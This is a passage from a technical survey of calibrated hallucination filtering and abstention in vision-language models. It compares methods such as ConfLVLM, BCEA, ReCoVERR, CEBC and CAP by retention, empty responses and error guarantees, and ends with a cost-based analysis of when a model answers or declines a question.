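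Empty responses also weaken a guarantee because they count as error-free. If at most a share α of all responses contain an error and a share e are empty, the error rate among non-empty responses can be as high as α/(1 − e). With α = 0.1 and 57% empty responses, up to 23% of the non-empty ones may contain an error. At the same α, if 90% or more of the responses are empty, every non-empty response may contain an error without violating the guarantee.

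When text-only models answer from retrieved documents, a guarantee can hold even though most responses are empty. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses questions that require information from several documents. At a guarantee level of 95%, 97.2% of GPT-4o-mini's responses on the HotpotQA dataset, counting empty ones, had no unsupported claim. Only 10.8% of the responses contained any text, and 78.5% of those were fully supported, well below the 95% level. (Dividing the published averages gives 74% instead of 78.5%. Averaging over repeated runs might explain the difference.)

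The result depends on the system. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested six combinations of model and dataset at the same level. Across the six, 17% to 60% of responses were non-empty, and 89% to 96% of the non-empty responses were fully supported. The filter kept 11% to 43% of the claims.

### Empty responses in nine settings

The table gives the risk and the rate of empty responses that Atabuzzaman and colleagues report for each combination of task and model. The third number in each cell is the calculated risk among non-empty responses.

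| Task and model | CLIP (ConfLVLM) | Token probability | Layer stability | Verification probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.102 / 57% / 0.24 | 0.045 / 74% / 0.17 | 0.030 / 64% / 0.08 | 0.054 / 25% / 0.07 |
| Everyday scenes, Phi-3.5 | 0.094 / 65% / 0.27 | 0.068 / 64% / 0.19 | 0.042 / 65% / 0.12 | 0.065 / 23% / 0.08 |
| Everyday scenes, Llama-3.2 | 0.105 / 51% / 0.21 | 0.045 / 64% / 0.13 | 0.067 / 73% / 0.25 | 0.037 / 13% / 0.04 |
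| Everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.039 / 42% / 0.07 | 0.053 / 53% / 0.11 | 0.075 / 61% / 0.19 | 0.045 / 0% / 0.05 |
| Everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL | 0.063 / 30% / 0.09 | 0.035 / 12% / 0.04 | 0.070 / 43% / 0.12 | 0.036 / 0% / 0.04 |
| Birds, cars and dogs, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.015 / 61% / 0.04 | 0.022 / 83% / 0.13 | 0.052 / 91% / 0.58 | 0.003 / 78% / 0.01 |
| Birds, cars and dogs, Phi-3.5 | 0.047 / 63% / 0.13 | 0.030 / 77% / 0.13 | 0.039 / 88% / 0.33 | 0.059 / 8% / 0.06 |
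| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.073 / 77% / 0.32 | 0.070 / 92% / 0.88 | 0.020 / 94% / 0.33 | 0.075 / 40% / 0.13 |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5 | 0.095 / 68% / 0.30 | 0.040 / 88% / 0.33 | 0.035 / 87% / 0.27 | 0.020 / 53% / 0.04 |

The CLIP column seems to mix two definitions of risk. Its first three values match Li and colleagues' shares of responses with an error. The other six cannot be shares of responses in a single test set, because the test sets have 100 and 116 responses, and no whole number out of either total gives those values. They are probably average hallucinated shares, like the values in the other columns.

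Verification probability had the fewest empty responses in eight of the nine settings. The exception is LLaVA-1.5's captions of birds, cars and dogs, where it left 78% of responses empty, compared with 61% for CLIP, even though it ranked claims better overall (AUROC 0.765 versus 0.655). The two methods calibrate their thresholds differently, and a strict limit depends mainly on the highest-scoring claims, which AUROC doesn't isolate. The filter's reported risk was also only 0.003, a small fraction of the error allowed.

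Verification probability had the lowest reported risk in only three of the nine settings. Layer stability, for example, had a lower risk on LLaVA-1.5's scenes (0.030 versus 0.054) and invoices (0.020 versus 0.075), but those lower figures came with many more empty responses. Among non-empty responses, verification probability had a lower risk than token probability and layer stability in all nine settings, and than CLIP in the six where the definitions appear to match.

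Token probability on LLaVA-1.5's invoices is the most extreme case. Of the 100 test responses, 92 were empty, and an average of about 88% of the claims in the other eight were hallucinated. The reported risk was still only 0.070, which is below the guaranteed limit of 0.170 and slightly better than the 0.075 for verification probability.

### Missing claims in non-empty responses

Filtering by verification probability produced no empty responses for the two Qwen models, but it still removed many correct claims. Its precision on Qwen3-VL's descriptions was 0.116, so it removed about 7.6 supported claims for every hallucinated one (0.884/0.116).

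The published results also set an upper bound on the share of supported claims that it removed. For any filter with true positive rate TPR and precision P, the ratio of supported claims removed to all hallucinated claims is

TPR × (1 − P)/P.

For Qwen3-VL, this is 0.794 × 0.884/0.116 = 6.05 with verification probability and 0.961 × 0.921/0.079 = 11.20 with layer stability. Both filters worked on the same claims, so verification probability removed 54% as many supported claims (6.05/11.20) as layer stability did. Layer stability removed at most all of the supported claims, so verification probability removed at most about 54% of them. The same calculation gives at most 58% for Qwen2.5-VL. The true shares could be lower, but the published figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

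If a filter keeps each claim with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, longer answers are less likely to end up empty. A six-claim answer would be empty 26% of the time (0.8⁶) and a twenty-claim answer only 1%, although both lose 80% of their claims on average. Comparing models by their rate of empty responses can therefore favor the one that gives longer answers.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* proposes conditional sufficient correctness to measure how much filtering damages an answer as a whole. The metric measures how many of the answers that contained enough information before filtering still do afterwards. This separates losses caused by the filter from gaps in the model's original answer. It would suit a VLM that answers a specific question about an image.

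### How discrimination and the base rate determine retention

Whether a filter can meet an error limit cheaply depends on how well its score discriminates and how many of the claims are hallucinated to begin with. With h as the base rate, rearranging the earlier formula for selective risk shows that the risk is at most α when

(1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) ≤ [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − h)/h].

The left side is the pass rate of hallucinated claims divided by the pass rate of supported claims. The right side depends only on the error limit α and the fraction of claims that are hallucinated. With α = 0.05 and half of the claims hallucinated, the right side is 1/19, so a supported claim must be at least 19 times as likely to pass the filter as a hallucinated one. If 8% are hallucinated, the right side is 0.61, and a supported claim must be at least about 1.7 times as likely to pass.

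Xu and colleagues prove an equivalent result. On a concave ROC curve, the best threshold is the point where the curve meets a straight line whose slope depends on α and h. At that point, the risk equals α and

retention = (1 − h)(1 − FPR)/(1 − α).

If the scores of supported and hallucinated claims follow normal distributions with the same variance and means d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to d = 1.41, and 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33. The table shows the retention calculated from this model at a selective risk of 5% and, in brackets, the share of supported claims that are kept.

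| Score | 8% of claims hallucinated | 33% hallucinated | 50% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.70 | 70% (72%) | 0.7% (1%) | 0.02% (0.04%) |
| AUROC 0.84 | 91% (94%) | 25% (36%) | 9% (17%) |
| AUROC 0.95 | 96% (over 99%) | 59% (84%) | 37% (71%) |
| Perfect score | 97% (100%) | 71% (100%) | 53% (100%) |

With an AUROC of 0.84, retention falls from 91% to 9% as the base rate rises from 8% to 50%. At the 50% base rate, improving the AUROC to 0.95 raises retention to 37%. Even a perfect score could keep only 53% of the claims, because the guarantee requires removing nearly half of them.

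Retention therefore overstates the loss of correct content when many claims are hallucinated. Its fall from 91% to 9% still reflects a substantial loss, since the share of supported claims kept falls from 94% to 17%.

#### The frontier that BCEA's authors measured

Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,440 claims about whether an object was present, half of them false. Their black-image score had an AUROC of 0.838. Without further views of the image, the filter could assert 18% of the claims while keeping selective risk at or below 5%. With a limit of 20%, it could assert 40%.

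Half of the claims in this test were false, so a good filter would have withheld about half in any case. By the formula above, the filter kept about 34% of the supported claims at 5% risk and 64% at 20% risk.

The normal model predicts retention of about 42% at 20% risk, close to the measured 40%. At 5% risk, it predicts only about 9%, half the measured figure. The difference may come from a group of supported claims with unusually high scores, perhaps claims about large, clearly visible objects. AUROC alone therefore gives only a rough estimate of retention at a strict limit. The measured frontier is somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the risk on the same claims.

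Certifying the limit removes more content. In the larger experiment described earlier, with 3,000 balanced claims, the certified filter asserted 14% of claims at 5% risk and 28% at 20%, compared with 18% and 40% on the uncertified frontier. The two experiments used different samples, so these differences only roughly indicate how much content is lost to certification.

Results on LLaVA-1.5's own captions show how much the base rate of hallucination matters. Xu and colleagues took one object claim from each of 1,563 captions, and 20.6% of these claims were hallucinated. The score separated correct from hallucinated claims less well than in the balanced test, with an AUROC of 0.769, but under a 20% risk limit the certified filter without further views asserted 75% of the claims, compared with 28% in the balanced test. Little filtering was needed because the unfiltered risk was already close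 to the limit.

At stricter limits, this advantage disappeared. The filter asserted 24% of the caption claims under a 10% limit and none under a 5% limit. Calculations from the normal model give about 61% and 26%, so certification may have removed much of the content, although the true score distributions may also differ from the model. About 780 claims were available for calibration, and a 5% limit requires at least 101 accepted claims with no errors.

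#### When the unfiltered text already meets the limit

If the base rate is below α, a limit on selective risk requires no filtering, apart from the margin for chance. Some newer models have base rates this low on everyday scenes. The recovered base rate for GPT-4o-mini is about 5%, so its unfiltered claims would meet a 10% limit on selective risk. ConfLVLM nevertheless removed about 84% of the model's supported claims, because 49% of the model's responses contained at least one error and ConfLVLM had to reduce that share to 10%.

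A limit on errors in whole responses becomes stricter for each claim as answers get longer. If errors were independent, 90% of ten-claim responses would be free of errors only if each claim had an error rate of about 1.05%, or about 0.53% for twenty-claim responses. For a model with a base error rate of 5%, reducing selective risk to 1.05% with an AUROC of 0.84 would keep about 59% of supported claims in the normal model (calculated). ConfLVLM's CLIP score was close to chance on GPT-4o-mini's claims, so it kept far fewer.

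For Qwen3-VL, the margin that the calibration procedure leaves for chance probably caused much of the loss of supported claims. At most about 8% of the model's claims were hallucinated (calculated from the precision and TPR of layer stability), while IntroConformal guarantees that the average hallucinated share is at most 17%. The unfiltered descriptions probably met that limit already, unless the errors were concentrated in short responses. But the calibration procedure accepts a threshold only if the average share observed on the calibration images is at most 4.6%. To meet this stricter limit, it removed up to about half of the supported claims.

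### Accepting some errors to keep more content

ConfLVLM's tolerance λ lets users trade some accuracy for more content. At λ = 2, a scene description may contain two minor errors, such as a wrong colour and a wrong position, but no invented object. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 2 at a guarantee level of 90%. Li and colleagues report the shares of responses with an error, while retention is calculated from their TPR and F1 values and the base rates recovered earlier.

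| Model | Retention, λ = 0 | Retention, λ = 2 | Responses with an error, λ = 0 | Responses with an error, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9% | 18% | 10% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 7% | 19% | 9% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 7% | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 48% | 10% | 29% |

At the higher tolerance, retention doubled or tripled, and so did the share of responses with an error. For GPT-4o-mini, about 5% of the asserted claims were hallucinated at both settings, the same as without a filter.

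For a given score, α and λ affect the output only through the threshold, so changing either one moves the filter along the same ROC curve. For GPT-4o-mini, raising λ to 2 at a guarantee level of 90% (which caught 54% of the hallucinated claims) had almost the same effect as keeping λ at 0 and lowering the guarantee level to 70% (which caught 51%). When Li and colleagues made both changes together, the filter removed no hallucinated claims, and 49% of the responses contained an error, the same share as before filtering.

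Li and colleagues tested a wider range of tolerances with Llama-3.2. Without a filter, three quarters of its descriptions had at least ten claims, and more than half had a loss of 3 or more. At λ = 3 and a guarantee level of 90%, the median description had four claims, and more than three quarters had a loss below 2. For a photograph, it may be reasonable to give up a long description with several errors for a short one with few, but λ = 3 still permits one invented object.

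The same number allows very different errors in other fields. In the radiology study, a claim that contradicts the radiologist's report adds 3 to the loss, an implausible addition adds 2, and a plausible one adds 1. For MAIRA-2, raising the tolerance λ from 0 to 3 cut the share of empty reports by more than half. Li and colleagues describe the remaining error as relatively low, since the median loss of the unfiltered reports was 7. Yet at λ = 3, a report can contain a claim that contradicts the radiologist's report and still count as acceptable. The range of their plot implies that the filter removed more than half of MAIRA-2's claims even at the highest tolerance plotted.

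For invoices, a wrong amount or date adds 3 to the error score, a wrong field or item adds 2, and a misspelling or similar slip adds 1. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 as the main setting, which tolerates one slip but no wrong amounts. At λ = 3, a description can give the wrong total and still count as acceptable. As before, raising the tolerance reduced both the number of claims removed from LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions and the share of empty responses. Judging from the plots, the filter still removed more than 60% of the claims at every tolerance.

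## What can a model do instead of withholding a claim?

Instead of withholding a doubtful claim, a system can gather more evidence, edit the doubtful words, or accept more risk on some inputs than on others. In the pizza example, the filter withheld a true claim about a wine glass because its score of 0.927 fell just short of the threshold. A closer look at the table in the image might have confirmed the claim. All three methods can save correct content, but they can also invalidate the guarantee if the system doesn't recalibrate afterwards.

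### Looking again at part of the image

BCEA, the method of Xu and colleagues, can assert a claim, withhold it, or examine the image further. It works in four steps:

1. The VLM scores the claim on the whole image, using the drop in average log-probability when a black image replaces the real one.
2. If this first score falls within a borderline band, such as −1 to 1, the system cuts five overlapping views from the image, one at each corner and one in the centre.
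3. The VLM scores the claim on each view, and the system keeps the highest of the six scores.
4. The system asserts the claim if that final score reaches the threshold.

For a borderline claim, the final score is therefore

s = max[ℓ(image), ℓ(view 1), …, ℓ(view 5)] − ℓ(black image).

Taking the maximum score across views makes sense for a claim such as "there is a kite", because the kite only has to be visible in one view. In one of the paper's examples, this claim scored 0.08 on the whole image and 1.30 on a crop that enlarged the kite. Averaging weakens that evidence by including views that miss the object. On a set of 360 claims, the AUROC was 0.807 without extra views, 0.817 with the average over five views, and 0.842 with the maximum.

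#### Why the old threshold no longer works

The maximum can never be lower than the first score, so a system that keeps a threshold calibrated on first scores still asserts every claim it would have asserted before, plus any that a crop raises above the threshold. A hallucinated claim also has five extra chances to score that high.

Let w be the newly admitted share of all asserted claims. The selective risk becomes

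(1 − w) × old risk + w × risk among the newly admitted claims.

The calibration limits the hallucination risk only for claims the filter lets through without the extra views. Suppose the filter lets through 100 claims, 10 of them hallucinated, and the extra views let through another 50, of which 20 are hallucinated. The risk rises from 10% to 20% (30 of 150).

Xu and colleagues tested this naive version on the 3,000 object claims described earlier, and it exceeded the limit on all 300 random splits. Under a 20% limit, it asserted 80% of the claims. About half the claims in this balanced set were true, so at least 37% of the asserted ones were hallucinated (calculated).

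The solution is to treat the whole procedure, including the band and the crops, as the score. Each calibration claim goes through the same steps as a new claim, and the system chooses its threshold from the final scores. Extra views raise the scores of hallucinated calibration claims too, so the procedure can respond with a higher threshold. In the kite example, recalibration raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49, and the claim still passed. (Neither number lies on the fixed grid of half-unit steps, so the example appears to use the uncertified version of BCEA.)

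The Clopper–Pearson certificate then applies as it did to the simpler score, because the proof requires only that the procedure be fixed without reference to the calibration data. The system can also take views one at a time and stop early, provided the decision to stop depends only on the current claim.

#### How much content the extra views recover

The table gives the share of the 3,000 claims that each version asserted. The last column gives the share of splits in which the measured risk exceeded the limit.

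| Version | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra views, certified | 14% | 23% | 28% | 0% |
| Extra views for every claim, certified | 7% | 22% | 41% | 0% |
| Extra views for borderline claims, certified | 6% | 32% | 42% | 0% |
| "Practical" version, not certified | 32% | 43% | 52% | 21%, 11% and 16% |
| Extra views with the old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

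Looking again at borderline claims raised retention from 23% to 32% at a 10% limit, but lowered it from 14% to 6% at a 5% limit. Xu and colleagues attribute that loss to the wider search over seven bands, because the stricter correction it requires had by itself cut the simple filter's retention to 4%.

The search can't be the whole explanation, because the version that takes extra views for every claim tests only 17 thresholds, the same number as the simple filter, and it still kept only 7%. Taking the maximum raises some hallucinated claims to high scores, and a 5% limit allows very few of those. Taking extra views only for borderline claims reduces this problem and also cuts the computation from five extra passes through the model per claim to about two.

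The gain at 10% also depends on how the band is chosen. When Xu and colleagues chose the band on a separate pilot sample, retention at 10% was 23%, no better than without extra views, although there was still a gain at 20%, where retention was 41%. They describe this as the same conclusion, but it makes the gain at 10% look less secure.

The practical version is the uncorrected search described earlier, so its higher retention comes without a certificate.

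#### Choosing where to look

A fixed set of crops can cut through a small object or miss it, so Xu and colleagues also used CLIP to select views. CLIP compares many candidate windows with a phrase such as "a photo of a kite", and the system keeps the five closest matches. For small objects, this raised the average gain in score from 0.25 to 0.43. The AUROC rose from 0.824 without extra views to 0.862 with the fixed crops and 0.882 with the CLIP-selected crops.

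In the uncertified version, retention under a 10% limit rose from 28% to 33% and then 37%. With certification and extra views for every claim, retention using CLIP's crops was 6%, 23% and 41% at the three limits. Only the 41% is better than the result without extra views. A better average ranking didn't improve retention at the stricter limits, where a few high-scoring hallucinations matter most.

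Stopping early saves extra passes without changing any decision, because once one view takes the score over the threshold, later views can't bring it back down. It cut the average number of extra passes from 5 to about 4.0 at the 10% limit and 3.2 at the 20% limit.

#### POPE and the model's own captions

On POPE, the benchmark of questions about absent objects, extra views improved AUROC for all four VLMs at all three levels of difficulty. The largest improvement was for LLaVA-NeXT on randomly chosen absent objects, from 0.56 to 0.72. Retention under a 10% limit also rose in every case. For LLaVA-1.5, it rose from 28% to 36% on random objects and from 3% to 7% on objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

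These results are also uncertified, and claims about the same image could fall in both the calibration half and the test half. With one claim per image and about 500 images per model, the certified version asserted at most 4% of claims under a 10% limit. Under a 20% limit, extra views raised that share from 15% to 25% for LLaVA-1.5 and from zero to 17% for InternVL2.

The test on captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote itself is closer to ordinary use. Under a 10% risk limit, extra views raised certified retention from 24% to 34% of claims. Since 20.6% of the claims were hallucinated, the filter kept roughly 39% to 43% of the supported claims with extra views, compared with 27% to 30% without them (calculated for a risk between zero and 10%). Extra views made no difference under a 5% limit, where the filter kept no claims either way, and almost none under a 20% limit, where it kept about three quarters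 of them.

BCEA gives a strong guarantee and recovers a moderate amount of content. It needs about two extra passes per claim, or about twenty for a description with ten claims. Its main limitation is that it still has no working check for counts or colours, and the caption test covered only objects.

### Asking follow-up questions

More evidence can also come from asking the model related questions. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReCoVERR, a method for VLMs that answer questions about images. In one example, a VLM correctly answers "two" when asked how many colours the floor tiles have, but its confidence is low. When asked what the colours are, it confidently answers "red and white", which implies that there are two.

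ReCoVERR starts when the model's confidence in an answer is below the threshold. It turns the question and answer into a statement and gathers some general information from an object detector and a captioning model. A language model then writes ten follow-up questions, which the VLM answers. The system keeps an answer as evidence if it passes two tests:

- The VLM's confidence is at least 1 − r, where r is the error rate that the user tolerates.
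- The evidence matters to the original statement. A language model estimates how probable the statement is given the evidence and given its negation, and the two estimates must differ by at least 0.2.

The system gives its answer if the language model assigns the original statement a probability of at least 90% based on the combined evidence. Otherwise it asks more questions, for up to ten rounds, and abstains if the evidence is still insufficient.

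Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on 1,075 questions from A-OKVQA, a benchmark that requires common sense and outside knowledge. With a 20% tolerance, LLaVA-1.5 answered 72.7% of the questions, up from 59.3%, and the share of its correct answers that reached the user rose from 69.9% to 81.9%. With a 10% tolerance, it answered 45.4%, up from 25.1%.

The added answers raised the error rate. At the 10% tolerance, the error rate exceeded the limit by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points in all five configurations of three VLMs. For LLaVA-1.5 at the 20% tolerance, the overall error rate rose from 16.5% to 19.5%, which is still within the limit. But about a third of the added answers must have been wrong (calculated), although the method aims for at most 20%. The overall rate stayed below 20% because the confident answers that the model would have given anyway were wrong less often.

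The confidence test can't prevent this. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a conclusion can be no more reliable than any piece of evidence it depends on. If a conclusion needs three independent facts, each 90% certain, all three are true only 73% of the time. The VLM also answers the follow-up questions itself, so one misreading of the image can produce several pieces of false evidence that agree with each other.

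ReCoVERR has no finite-sample guarantee, and its settings don't transfer reliably between datasets. When Srinivasan and colleagues reused settings from A-OKVQA on another knowledge benchmark, OK-VQA, one VLM's error rate reached 25.7% against a tolerance of 20%. One possible remedy, based on Xu and colleagues' theorem, is to fix the whole questioning procedure, use the statement's final probability as the score, and calibrate a threshold on that score. The method would still require a lot of computation, because a hard question can need up to 100 extra answers from the VLM, plus the checks on each one.

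### Editing the text

When further evidence counts against a claim, the system can correct the text. If a caption mentions a wolf and the image shows a dog, replacing "wolf" with "dog" keeps the rest of the sentence and adds a true fact.

*CEBC* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines editing with a calibrated threshold. The VLM first writes one or more answers. An object detector then gives confidence scores for the objects mentioned, and CEBC revises or deletes mentions that fall below the threshold, which is a quantile of the detector's scores on a small calibration set. Finally, CEBC selects among candidate texts, putting agreement with the detector first and then penalising unnecessary length and changes of wording.

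Mishra and colleagues evaluated captions with the two CHAIR measures, which *HaloProbe* (2026) defines as follows:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions.

CHAIR_I resembles selective risk, and CHAIR_S resembles the share of bad responses that ConfLVLM limits, but both count only objects. Deleting every object mention would reduce CHAIR_S to zero, so a CHAIR score should be reported with a measure of lost content.

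Mishra and colleagues report lower hallucination rates across several VLMs, both on captions from two datasets and on POPE. They also report equal or better CIDEr, BLEU and CLIPScore. CIDEr and BLEU compare a caption's wording with captions written by people, and CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how similar the text is to the image. These scores are useful for checking that a method hasn't simply deleted much of the caption, but they are weaker evidence that true details survive. A reference caption may never mention the wine glass, and CLIP separated true from false details poorly in the tests described earlier.

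#### What the detector's threshold guarantees

Setting a detector's threshold at a quantile of calibration scores does not directly control the share of false claims in the finished text. If the calibration scores come from absent objects and the threshold is their 90th percentile, about one absent object in ten passes. Assuming all real objects pass, about 9% of the remaining mentions are hallucinated if the model hallucinates half of its mentions, and about 1% if it hallucinates 10% of them (both calculated). If the calibration scores come from present objects, the quantile limits how many true mentions the system deletes, but not how many false ones it keeps.

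Editing and selection also change the text after the detector has scored it. A revised mention is a new claim, so the old mention's score doesn't apply to it. As with BCEA's extra views, a guarantee about the final captions would require calibration on captions that had gone through the whole process.

Deciding what counts as a claim is also difficult. "There are no dogs on the beach" contains the word "dogs" but doesn't assert that any are present. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), which builds a benchmark from the captions of five VLMs, leaves words such as "table", "seat" and "container" out of its matching list because they often don't refer to the object category being matched. A system that edits every matching word could damage a correct sentence.

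Editing takes fairly little compute. CEBC doesn't require training the VLM, and most of the extra work is running a detector and, if the user wants a choice of answers, generating several. CEBC handles only mentions of objects, and it can't check objects that its detector doesn't cover.

#### Earlier correction and decoding methods

Two older methods, Woodpecker and contrastive decoding, have no calibrated error limit. Woodpecker corrects the finished text, while contrastive decoding changes how the model generates text by favouring words that depend on the actual input.

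In the earlier comparison on 100 photographs, Atabuzzaman and colleagues counted 91% of IntroConformal's responses as accurate. They reported 41% for Woodpecker, a figure they took from Li and colleagues. Those counts include empty responses, and removing them changes the comparison considerably.

| Method | Accurate responses, as published | Empty responses | Accurate responses that contain text |
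|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 41 | 0 (assumed) | 41 |
| ConfLVLM | 90 | 57 | 33 |
| IntroConformal | 91 | 25 | 66 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that Woodpecker always returns some text, as methods that rewrite answers normally do. IntroConformal's lead over Woodpecker falls from 50 responses to 25. ConfLVLM goes from 49 responses ahead of Woodpecker to 8 behind, so it gave users fewer accurate descriptions than the older method.

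Even this correction favours the filters, because a short response has fewer chances to contain an error. By the earlier estimate, IntroConformal removed about two thirds of the supported claims from these descriptions, and the comparison gives no equivalent figure for Woodpecker. Unlike Woodpecker, IntroConformal lets a user choose a limit on its error, which is a clear advantage. To find out which method gives more accurate text, researchers would have to compare them at the same number of supported claims per response.

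### Changing the risk level from case to case

The filters described so far apply one threshold to every image. A system could instead accept more risk on inputs where a partial answer is still valuable, and less on others. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues developed one such method, Conformalized Abstention Policy (CAP), and tested it mainly on multiple-choice questions. CAP can return a single answer, a set of possible answers, or no answer.

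The preprint *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) describes CAP, a method that uses two risk levels, α and β, to set two thresholds for the model's uncertainty about its top option. Below the first threshold, CAP tends to give that option alone. Between the two, it tends to give a set of options, and above the second it tends to abstain. It chooses among these responses at random, with probabilities that depend on how far the uncertainty is from each threshold.

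A small neural network learns which values of α and β to use. It proposes a pair, the system computes the thresholds and measures the results, and a reward shifts the network towards pairs that worked well. The reward is the negative of this cost:

cost = (1 − accuracy) + λ₁ × average set size + λ₂ × abstention rate − λ₃ × (1 − abstention rate) − λ₄ × diversity.

The last term encourages a mixture of the three kinds of response, and the λ weights set the importance of each goal. Unlike the guarantees for claim filters, this objective directly penalizes abstaining.

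With CAP, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.6 averaged 0.800 over five datasets, compared with 0.739 and 0.707 for two standard conformal methods. On one dataset, though, the AUROC for the 13-billion-parameter version was 0.638 with CAP and 0.684 with the better standard method. Tayebati and colleagues also report calibration errors 70% to 85% lower.

Two features of the preprint make these results hard to interpret. The training procedure computes its reward on a test set, so if the reported scores come from the same questions, they are too favourable. The reported guarantee level also counts it as a success when the model avoids a wrong answer by abstaining. This level averaged 93.4% for the 34-billion-parameter model, against a target of 90%, but users who received no answer might not consider the outcome a success.

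#### What adaptation does to the guarantee

Ordinary conformal prediction fixes α in advance. If α varies with the input, its average no longer gives the actual error rate. Suppose half of the questions are easy and always succeed, while the hard half succeed 64% of the time when α is 0.18. Using α = 0.18 for every question gives the guaranteed 82% success rate overall. Using α = 0.02 for easy questions and 0.18 for hard ones lowers the average α to 0.10, which would imply 90% success, but the actual rate is still 82% (calculated).

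The preprint's method has another gap, similar to the one in naive BCEA. It sets its thresholds using the probability of the correct option on calibration questions, but applies them to the probability of the option the model rates most probable on new questions. With a threshold of 0.6 on one minus the probability, a standard prediction set would contain every option with a probability of at least 0.4. If two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, it would include both, while CAP will often return only the first.

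The conference version, *CAP* (2025), describes risk levels chosen separately for each input and offers a different assurance, Policy-Calibrated Coverage, which ensures that the learned policy's measured success rate is a reliable estimate of its true rate. This is weaker than a 90% guarantee, because a policy that succeeds 82% of the time would satisfy it if its measured rate were near 82%. In the experiments, the policy did maintain the 90% target.

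The conference version also extends the method to free text by learning how strictly to filter the claims in each response. Choosing a risk level takes little computation beyond the model's usual scores, so CAP needs less computation at inference than BCEA or ReCoVERR, but its policy has to be trained first. A user who needs a fixed error limit could freeze the trained policy and, as BCEA does with its extra views, calibrate its final decisions on labelled examples not used in training.

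## When should a model refuse a whole question, and what does refusing cost?

Some questions about an image have a single short answer. If a user photographs a medicine bottle and asks for the dose, the system can only state a dose or decline, because it can't keep part of the answer and filter the rest. The better choice depends on how likely the stated dose is to be right, how much harm a wrong one would do, and what the user loses by getting no answer.

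### The break-even probability

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and an error costs c points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p).

This is more than a refusal earns when

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 9, it should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 90%. With c = 0, it should always answer.

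The table applies the rule to 100 invented questions. The model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, a 70% chance on each of another 20, and a 30% chance on each of the last 20.

| Questions the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77 | 23 | 77 | 54 | −130 |
| The 80 with at least a 70% chance | 71 | 9 | 71 | 62 | −10 |
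| The 60 with a 95% chance | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | 30 |

The best policy depends on the cost, c. At c = 9, the model should refuse 40 questions, which gives up 20 correct answers to avoid 20 errors.

The rule applies to each question separately, so it is stricter than a limit on the average error rate. At c = 9, the model may answer a question only if its chance of error is at most 10%. A 10% limit on selective risk would also let the model answer 15 of the questions on which it has a 70% chance of being correct, because the easier questions lower the average error rate. Each of those 15 answers would lose 2 points on average at c = 9 (calculated).

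The rule also needs p to be a true probability, whereas a claim filter needs only a score that tends to rank correct claims above incorrect ones. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time will answer too often. Developers can avoid this by trying several thresholds on labelled questions and keeping the one with the highest total score.

Refusing can inconvenience users, for example by delaying them while they find someone else to ask. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and a refusal loses k points, the model should answer when its probability of being correct, p, satisfies p > (c − k)/(1 + c). With c = 9, raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the required probability from 90% to 80%.

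### Putting a price on errors or limiting them

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, used this kind of score to compare models that may refuse questions about images. They call it effective reliability. For a question x,

- Φ(x) = Acc(x) if the model answers and Acc(x) is above zero,
- Φ(x) = −c if the model answers and Acc(x) is zero,
- Φ(x) = 0 if the model refuses.

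Acc(x) is the usual accuracy for VQA v2, a benchmark in which ten people answered each question. An answer gets a credit of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 if it matches one, two or three of theirs (calculated from the averaging rule), and full credit if it matches four or more. Effective reliability is therefore more lenient than the simple rule, because it does not penalize an answer that at least one person gave.

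An earlier metric gave refusals a negative score. Whitehead and colleagues scored them zero so that a model that refuses exactly when its answer is entirely wrong gets a score equal to its ordinary accuracy, the highest it can reach. They tested penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for wrong answers, corresponding to break-even probabilities of 50%, 90.9% and 99.0% under the simple rule.

The results show that models of that time had to refuse most questions to keep their error rate very low. The best models had accuracies above 70%, but with errors limited to 1% of the questions they answered, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of all questions when they used the probability of their top answer to decide which to answer. In one case, a small network raised that share from 6.8% to 15.6% by predicting whether an answer was correct from the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer.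 Even at the higher share, a model with 70% accuracy would give up more than three quarters of its correct answers (calculated).

Users who can't easily assign a penalty to an error can instead limit selective risk, which for whole questions is the share of given answers that are wrong. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues call this share the false discovery rate. Their method uses the calibration answers whose uncertainty falls below a threshold to compute a Clopper–Pearson limit, as BCEA does for claims. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among the answers given should then be at most α.

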